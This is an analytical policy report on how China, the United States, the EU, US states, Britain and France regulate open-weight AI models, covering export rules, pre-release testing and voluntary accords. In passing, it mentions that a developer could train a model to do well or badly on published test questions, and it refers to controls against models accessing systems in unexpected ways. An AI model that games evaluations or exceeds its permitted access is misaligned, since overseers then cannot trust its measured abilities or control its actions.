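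Webster doubts that officials will act on such ideas out of fear of dissidents with open models, because the government already watches China's internet closely and the best models need expensive hardware. A serious cyberattack or a demonstration that a model could help create a new pathogen seems more likely to persuade them. Officials may remember how other countries blamed China for Covid. They may also think they can wait, because American labs will probably run into new dangers first. Waiting is reasonable if the warning arrives before a Chinese company publishes a model with the same problem, but Chinese labs are now only a few months behind the American ones.

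Chinese companies could also close their models without an order from Beijing. ByteDance keeps its main Doubao models closed. Alibaba offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its own service, then published the weights of the equivalent Qwen 3.8 model while seeking a share of the income other companies earn from hosting it. As Chinese developers get more chips and paying customers, they will have less reason to give away their best models.

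### The draft export rules of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of exports that are banned or require a licence. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) reports that those requiring a licence could include models with at least 2 trillion parameters or with certain world-leading abilities. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed that size. The list of outright bans includes the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and AI that generates and alters malicious code.

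The ministry's explanation, which 谢 and 黄 (2026) report in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, distinguishes between sending a restricted model abroad and letting foreigners use it over the internet:

| How a company provides a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| It has already published the technology | Outside the controls |
| It newly publishes it as open source | Eligible for an automatic licence |
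| It installs it locally for use abroad | Covered by the controls |
| It runs it abroad on its own cloud | Eligible for an automatic licence |
| It offers access through an API, website or app | Outside the controls |
| It supplies a lightweight version that runs on a user's device | Outside the controls |

Sharing restricted technology counts as an export if the technology moves from China to another country. Publishing weights therefore counts, but giving online access doesn't, because the model stays on the company's servers. The ministry said companies could in effect export as soon as they had filed the paperwork. It used the term "open source", which presumably includes models released with only their weights.

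In June, Washington had done almost the reverse by treating foreigners' online access to Anthropic's closed models as an export, a restriction it later lifted. Beijing's distinction makes more sense if the worry is losing control of a model, since a company can cut off an online customer but can't recall a file. Online access can matter just as much if the worry is immediate misuse by a hostile user.

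Under the draft, Chinese companies could still release open models, but the government would know about each release in advance, and officials could later stop giving automatic licences to models that worry them. It is unclear how they would treat a general model that is very good at writing malicious code. It might fall under a ban, and a company can't get a licence for a banned export. A model like GLM-5.3 could raise a similar question, because AI that helps find software vulnerabilities is on the restricted list.

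While the final rules are pending, China's Ministry of Commerce already requires companies to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad or license it for use there (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理*, 2026). The ministry took public comments on the draft rules until 15 November. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro that month, so the draft had not led every developer to keep its best model closed.

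Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) quotes the ministry's assurance that the rules do not target any country, and its concern about losing control of technology and letting it spread improperly. Whatever the motive, Beijing is building the means to stop Chinese developers from publishing their best models, so it is not safe to assume that they always will. If Beijing blocks those releases, Western restrictions on new models would reduce risk more than they do today, because attackers would have no equivalent Chinese model to download.

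### Countries that build no frontier models

Most governments don't have their own AI model and have to use somebody else's, such as an American or Chinese one. Many want a model that its maker can't switch off the way Anthropic switched off Fable 5.

Chinese scholars make a similar case for open weights within China, according to Cheung and Wang. With a foreign closed model, data leaves the country, nobody at home can inspect the system, and the owner can end the service. A closed model from a domestic company solves the first two problems, but its owner could still end the service. Only an organisation that holds the weights can run the model offline, on secret data, for as long as it likes. The same reasoning applies in Singapore, whose national AI programme built a model on Qwen.

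Beijing has tried to turn this need into influence. In July, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which promises to narrow the AI gap between rich and developing countries. China's commerce ministry has since promised to ease exports for cooperation among its members.

Dependence on Chinese models has its own problems. Luong notes that they may censor political topics, and that anyone who uses a service hosted by a Chinese company may expose private data. Running the model locally solves the data problem but not the censorship, and it takes hardware and skilled staff that poorer countries may lack. Beijing might also stop publishing, a worry summed up in the title of CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* Countries would keep the models they had downloaded, but these would gradually fall behind, and newer ones might be available only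 through servers that a foreign company controls. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) sensibly advise policymakers to find out how people use Chinese models before deciding what to do about them.

Sovereignty is a serious reason to want open models, and Lawfare published an essay criticizing the American debate for treating Chinese models as either contraband or free competition. But most public services don't need the newest frontier model. A country would lose little by downloading a model six months late, as long as it was sure to get it. It would lose a great deal if the strongest countries closed their models permanently. A government with no frontier developer would still have to deal with an epidemic that someone else's open model had helped start, so it has reason to want safety tests as well as access.

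### What a state can enforce after release

Once a developer publishes weights, governments have few good ways to control them. The reporter Tony Peng, quoted in Tech Policy Press, says that copies spread around the world "in minutes" and that an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. An essay in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads one, which would defeat the purpose of open release and do little about domestic misuse. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any American licensing system should include protections for speech, even though it is unclear whether weights qualify as protected speech.

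Putting a developer on the US Entity List doesn't stop it from releasing open-weight models, because the list only limits what other companies may sell to it. The Commerce Department added Z.ai in January 2025, and the company has since published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

Khawam concludes in the September 2026 Lawfare analysis that export controls can still work after developers have lost control of their weights, but only at the right chokepoints, the few places through which everyone has to pass. The weights file is clearly not one of them. FDD's list of chokepoints includes advanced chips, the networks that link them, and fast memory, all physical goods, and only a few companies make the best ones. Controls on these goods mostly affect which models a rival can train next. They do little about a model that is already public, except to limit how many copies people can run.

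That limit has some value because, as Webster notes, the most capable models can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing such weights changes little, because few people could run them at a scale that threatens national security. The hardware requirement is somewhat reassuring about mass cyberattacks but less so about biological attacks, for which a group might need only one copy of a model and a few weeks of rented computing. Smaller models are also likely to catch up.

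MacCarthy's plan to act through hosting sites and cloud companies would keep a dangerous model from most ordinary users, but not from a careful criminal or a foreign state. The claim that restrictions can't remove the danger is therefore mostly right about models that are already public, but much weaker for unpublished models, because each government can still stop its own developers from releasing them.

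### Whether Washington and Beijing could agree on releases

If only the home government can stop a release, and most of the strongest closed and open models come from the United States and China, the obvious answer is for the two countries to reach an agreement. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they have already agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, and that in September they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The channel would help after someone had used an open model in an attack, but it would not stop the model from being released.

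Open models had received surprisingly little attention before the September summit, according to Hedlin. But the American and Chinese governments have some common ground. China's commerce ministry said in October that it wanted to work with other countries on the spread of AI technology and the risk of losing control of it. Both governments worry about AI that can attack critical infrastructure, and neither country would be safe from an engineered epidemic. An essay in Lawfare calls it a fallacy that America can't risk regulating AI because China won't. China's detailed rules for AI services and its new draft rules on exports support that view, though many of the existing rules concern censorship rather than catastrophic risk.

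The most realistic agreement seems to be a narrow one, in which each government would test whether its own developers' models can help with biological weapons and block the release of weights that fail. Compliance would be easier to check than with most arms control. Although a country can train a model in secret, publishing the weights for anyone to download is a public act, so the other side could test any new release within days. The weights would already be available by then, so the agreement would depend on governments valuing future cooperation enough to make their developers comply.

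The dispute over distillation makes such a deal harder, because it gives Chinese officials another reason to distrust American safety proposals. Developers in other countries could also publish a dangerous model, though few are near the frontier. And an agreement on biology would mostly not address cyberattacks, since each government has its own hackers and won't want to describe exactly what they can do.

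Competition with China is a good reason not to broadly restrict ordinary open models, because such restrictions would drive customers away from Western developers and do little to reduce danger. It is a much weaker reason to exempt the most capable unpublished models from testing, because the first country to publish a model with a dangerous new ability would give that ability to everyone, including its rivals.

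## What governments have done about open models

For now, the White House leaves American open models out of its pre-release review. By contrast, the European Union's exemption for open models ends once a model is powerful enough. Most other rules don't mention open weights, so their effect on open developers depends on how lawmakers define a release and which companies they regulate.

### American policy in 2025

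The Biden administration's export rule of January 2025 relied on marginal risk. It would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted published weights and any closed model weaker than the best open one, because foreigners could already download something better. The threshold would therefore have risen each time a developer published a stronger open model, so the least cautious developer would have set it for everyone.

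The Trump administration withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 and promised a replacement. The law firm Jenner & Block listed possible replacements in *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, including worldwide licensing and targeted controls on places where smugglers resell chips. The government didn't use export controls on a model again until June 2026.

*America's AI Action Plan*, published by the White House in July 2025, supported open models. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* lists this support and the removal of regulations among the plan's measures to speed up innovation. The plan called for a new federal research strategy and better access to computing power for academics and start-ups. It left developers to decide whether to publish their models.

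Elsewhere in the plan, the administration warned that the most powerful systems might soon help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and it told CAISI to test for this. The administration therefore acknowledged the risk in 2025 but ranked it below American leadership. It did not say what should happen if tests showed that an open model had these dangerous capabilities.

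Supporters of openness welcomed the plan, but an analysis in Just Security noted that the executive branch had limited resources and influence over open models. Official enthusiasm has also been uneven. The White House's August 2026 list of 15 technologies critical to national security left out open-weight AI, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*.

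### From Mythos to the June export order

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 changed the administration's approach to closed models. The next month, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, as Anthropic and OpenAI had done in 2024. According to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, companies would provide versions with few or no safeguards, and an interagency group would look for dangers in hacking, biology and chemical weapons. This is close to the worst-case testing that safety researchers want for open models, though it is voluntary.

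Gordon (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that the Commerce Department's 12 June order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told Gordon that no government had previously ordered a developer to restrict a model by nationality.

The order also made open models more attractive. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in the same few days, and its shares rose more than 30% on the Monday. The company told customers that frontier intelligence should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment". A government that wants its citizens to depend less on Chinese models has reason not to give Chinese companies that argument.

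American export rules generally don't apply to technology that anyone can obtain without restriction, so they would have been of little use if Anthropic had already published the weights.

On 26 June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a think tank opposed to the administration, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that such steps amount to compulsory licensing without a law. OpenAI's statements support much of this argument, although the company could in principle have refused. American developers of open models have faced no comparable pressure.

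### The review of August 2026

President Trump had ordered a voluntary review of frontier models on 2 June, ten days before the export order. Executive Order 14409, which appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a process like this:

1. Officials develop classified tests of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting others, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
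2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still working on meets that description.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The government helps choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, not the public release. That suits a closed model like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected defenders first. A developer of an open model would have to add a release to partners before the public one, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

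The order does not mention open weights. It states only that it doesn't authorise compulsory licences for the development, "publication, release, or distribution" of models. The exclusion of open models came later, in the framework officials showed companies on 4 August.

Officials haven't explained the exclusion publicly. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests two reasons. The first is that a review would be ineffective because anyone can remove an open model's safeguards. This is a poor reason, since testers can measure how well a model hacks without its safeguards. The second is that the administration wants more American open models to compete with Chinese ones. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had said the administration was "extremely interested in looking at ways to build US open source", which makes this explanation more likely.

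Lobbying may also have played a part. MacCarthy, who criticises the exemption from safety reviews, thinks it was also won by a campaign that Nvidia and a new start-up group, the Little Tech Association, ran against proposed restrictions on Chinese models. Nvidia's Jensen Huang met Trump and two cabinet secretaries the week before officials presented the framework. The timing suggests a connection, but it doesn't show that Huang asked for the exemption or that the meetings were decisive.

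The exemption may be temporary. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies at the August meeting they were considering adding open models. This supports the view that the White House is postponing action rather than denying the danger. But officials have not published a condition for ending the postponement, and by early December they had announced no extension to open models, even after the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

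Even closed developers may not know whether the framework covers them. Xinhua, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that companies and officials might disagree about which abilities count as "state-of-the-art", though OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have to take part. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers as one of the things outsiders did not know.

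Officials have defended the secrecy by citing national security and saying that the framework is still changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, told Mitchell there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. He seems right. A developer could train a model to do well or badly on published test questions, but disclosing the level of ability that ends the exemption would help open developers plan without revealing those questions.

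Adding open models to the review would still leave a large gap, because the order covers cyberattack but not biology, where publishing weights probably helps defenders least. CAISI's separate agreements include biology, but they bind only the companies that signed them.

### The accord and its deadlines

On 29 September President Trump and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI), announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. The companies made voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in the Axios article *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

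The accord had no dates until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out what each company has now agreed to do:

- By 31 December 2026, form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

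No date yet says when the auditors must finish their work, and the commitments remain voluntary.

The controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This is meant to deal with loss of control, which the August review does not cover.

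The accord's deadlines apply to companies whether their models are open or closed, so Meta and Nvidia, which publish weights, have made the same promises as Anthropic. An auditor could examine how Meta tests a model before publishing it. But monitoring won't work on copies that run on other people's computers, and the accord doesn't include Reflection AI, the smaller American open developers or any Chinese company.

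More federal action may follow. A White House task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, and the headline of Deccan Chronicle's article, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), suggests it will favor limited regulation. In Congress, members have introduced the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. The Center for American Progress wants any federal power to restrict models to cover open ones, with public disclosure and court review. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a software trade group, asked lawmakers to preserve access to open models, citing lower costs across industries, as Dille (2026) reports in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*.

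### Where the European exemption ends

The EU's AI Act gives developers of open models a limited exemption. The developer of a general-purpose model normally has to keep technical documents for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. It can skip both if it publishes the weights, the architecture and instructions for use under a free and open-source licence. It still has to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

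The European Commission interprets "free and open-source" strictly. Under its July 2025 guidelines, a licence doesn't qualify if it bans commercial use or requires companies above a certain number of users to ask for permission. Meta's Llama licences have such a threshold, so some well-known open-weight models don't get the exemption.

The exemption also doesn't apply to any model that poses "systemic risk". The law defines this as a risk of large effects on the European market, public health, safety or society from abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also classify a model as posing systemic risk because of its abilities or its number of users, and a developer can argue that its model shouldn't be classified this way.

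The computing test can miss capable open models. Training takes roughly six operations for each active parameter and each token of text. DeepSeek's V3, on which the company based R1, activates 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

Training V3 took only a third of the compute set as the threshold, and the extra training that turned it into R1 was small by comparison, yet R1 performed comparably to OpenAI's o1. For efficient models like this, the Commission has to notice how capable they are and act on it, which again requires testing.

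A developer whose model crosses the threshold must tell the Commission within two weeks. It must then test the model, including by attacking it, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from intrusion and theft. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out how to do this and lists four risks to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Not all developers of open models object to such rules. Mistral signed the code, though Meta refused.

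Some of these duties fit open models badly. Nobody can steal weights that are already public, so the code's security commitments stop applying once the developer publishes the weights. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order them to withdraw a model, but withdrawal doesn't remove the copies people already have. For this reason, the law's preamble says early notice is especially important for models that developers plan to publish.

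The EU has therefore adopted much of the testing position. Its officials assume that danger depends on what a model can do, and that a very capable model shouldn't be exempt just because its weights are public. But the developer runs most of the tests itself and doesn't need official approval before release. A developer that misjudged its own model could still publish it, and would be fined only afterwards.

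### California, New York and Illinois

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down. Open developers had particularly disliked this requirement, even after an amendment limited it to copies the developer controlled. The law Newsom signed a year later is less strict and relies on disclosure.

The law treats open and closed releases alike. It defines "deploying" a model as making it available to others for use, modification or copying, which includes publishing its weights. Any developer of a frontier model must publish basic information about it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also explain how they assess catastrophic risk and summarise the results when they release a new model. A start-up with less revenue could therefore publish a frontier model without these additional risk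 disclosures.

The law also has an unusually good baseline for marginal risk. Information from a model doesn't count towards catastrophic risk if people can get much the same information from a source other than an AI model. A developer therefore can't excuse dangerous answers by pointing to the last open model that gave them, and small increases in risk from one model to the next still add up.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which could have stopped an open release. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's. Large developers will have to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours (California allows 15 days), though developers of open models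 can report only the incidents they hear about.

Illinois has a similar law that also starts in 2027 and requires yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028. The audits would help with a weakness in the other two states' laws, which mostly rely on companies to describe their own safety work. None of the three laws exempts a model because its weights are public or requires official permission to publish one.

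The federal government may try to block state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump directed the attorney general to sue states over AI laws that the Justice Department considers unconstitutional, and tied some federal funding to states' AI rules, according to Orrick's *5 Things to Know About Trump’s AI Executive Order* (2025). If the federal government won such cases without passing its own law, the largest American open developers would face little beyond voluntary commitments and European rules.

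### Britain and France since 2024

Britain has followed the Lords committee's advice on opportunity more closely than its advice on compulsory tests. In January 2025 the government backed a plan to expand public computing power twentyfold by 2030 and spread AI through the economy. That summer it announced a Meta-funded fellowship for engineers to build public-sector tools with open models.

The binding rules that Lord Vallance promised in November 2024 are not in force. No regulator has the powers the committee wanted to suspend a release or order a dangerous model removed from websites. Britain relies on AISI, which tests open and closed models and pays for research on safeguards that are harder to remove. In 2025, the government renamed the institute and told it to concentrate on security threats, including chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks.

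British policy is now fairly close to NTIA's 2024 recommendation to leave open models alone and monitor them carefully. Britain has monitored them better than most countries. But AISI couldn't have stopped Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3, and ministers haven't said what level of danger would make them act, so good measurements may not lead to a decision.

France has less freedom to set its own policy because it has to apply the AI Act. During negotiations over the law in late 2023, France joined Germany and Italy in asking for self-regulation of general-purpose models, but didn't get it for the most capable ones. The European Commission, rather than a French regulator, now supervises those models, including any that Mistral publishes.

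French national policy still concentrates on investment and independence from American suppliers. Macron announced €109 billion of mostly private investment at the 2025 summit, and in January 2026 the armed forces ministry signed an agreement to use Mistral's models. INESIA, the evaluation institute, cannot block a model's release. National policy largely follows the French commission's priorities, while European rules give catastrophic risk more weight than the commission did.

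### The rules side by side

| Jurisdiction | Rule | Are open models covered? | What it assumes about catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Export rule, January 2025 (withdrawn) | No | Controlling what people can already download achieves little |
| United States | AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Promoted | Real, but below American leadership |
| United States | Voluntary review, August 2026 | No, but officials may add them | Mainly a matter of hacking by the best closed models |
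| United States | White House Accord, September 2026 | Yes, if a signatory makes them | Companies can largely manage it themselves |
| European Union | AI Act | Partly exempt, until they pose systemic risk | Depends on ability, not on how a developer releases the model |
| California | SB 53 | Yes | Serious enough for disclosure, but not for official approval |
| New York | RAISE Act, from 2027 | Yes | Much the same, with faster incident reports |
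| Illinois | SB 315, from 2027 | Yes | Serious enough for outside audits |
| Britain | Voluntary testing by AISI | Yes, without power to block them | Serious enough to study, but not yet to legislate |
| France | AI Act and evaluation by INESIA | As in the rest of the EU | Secondary to investment in national policy |
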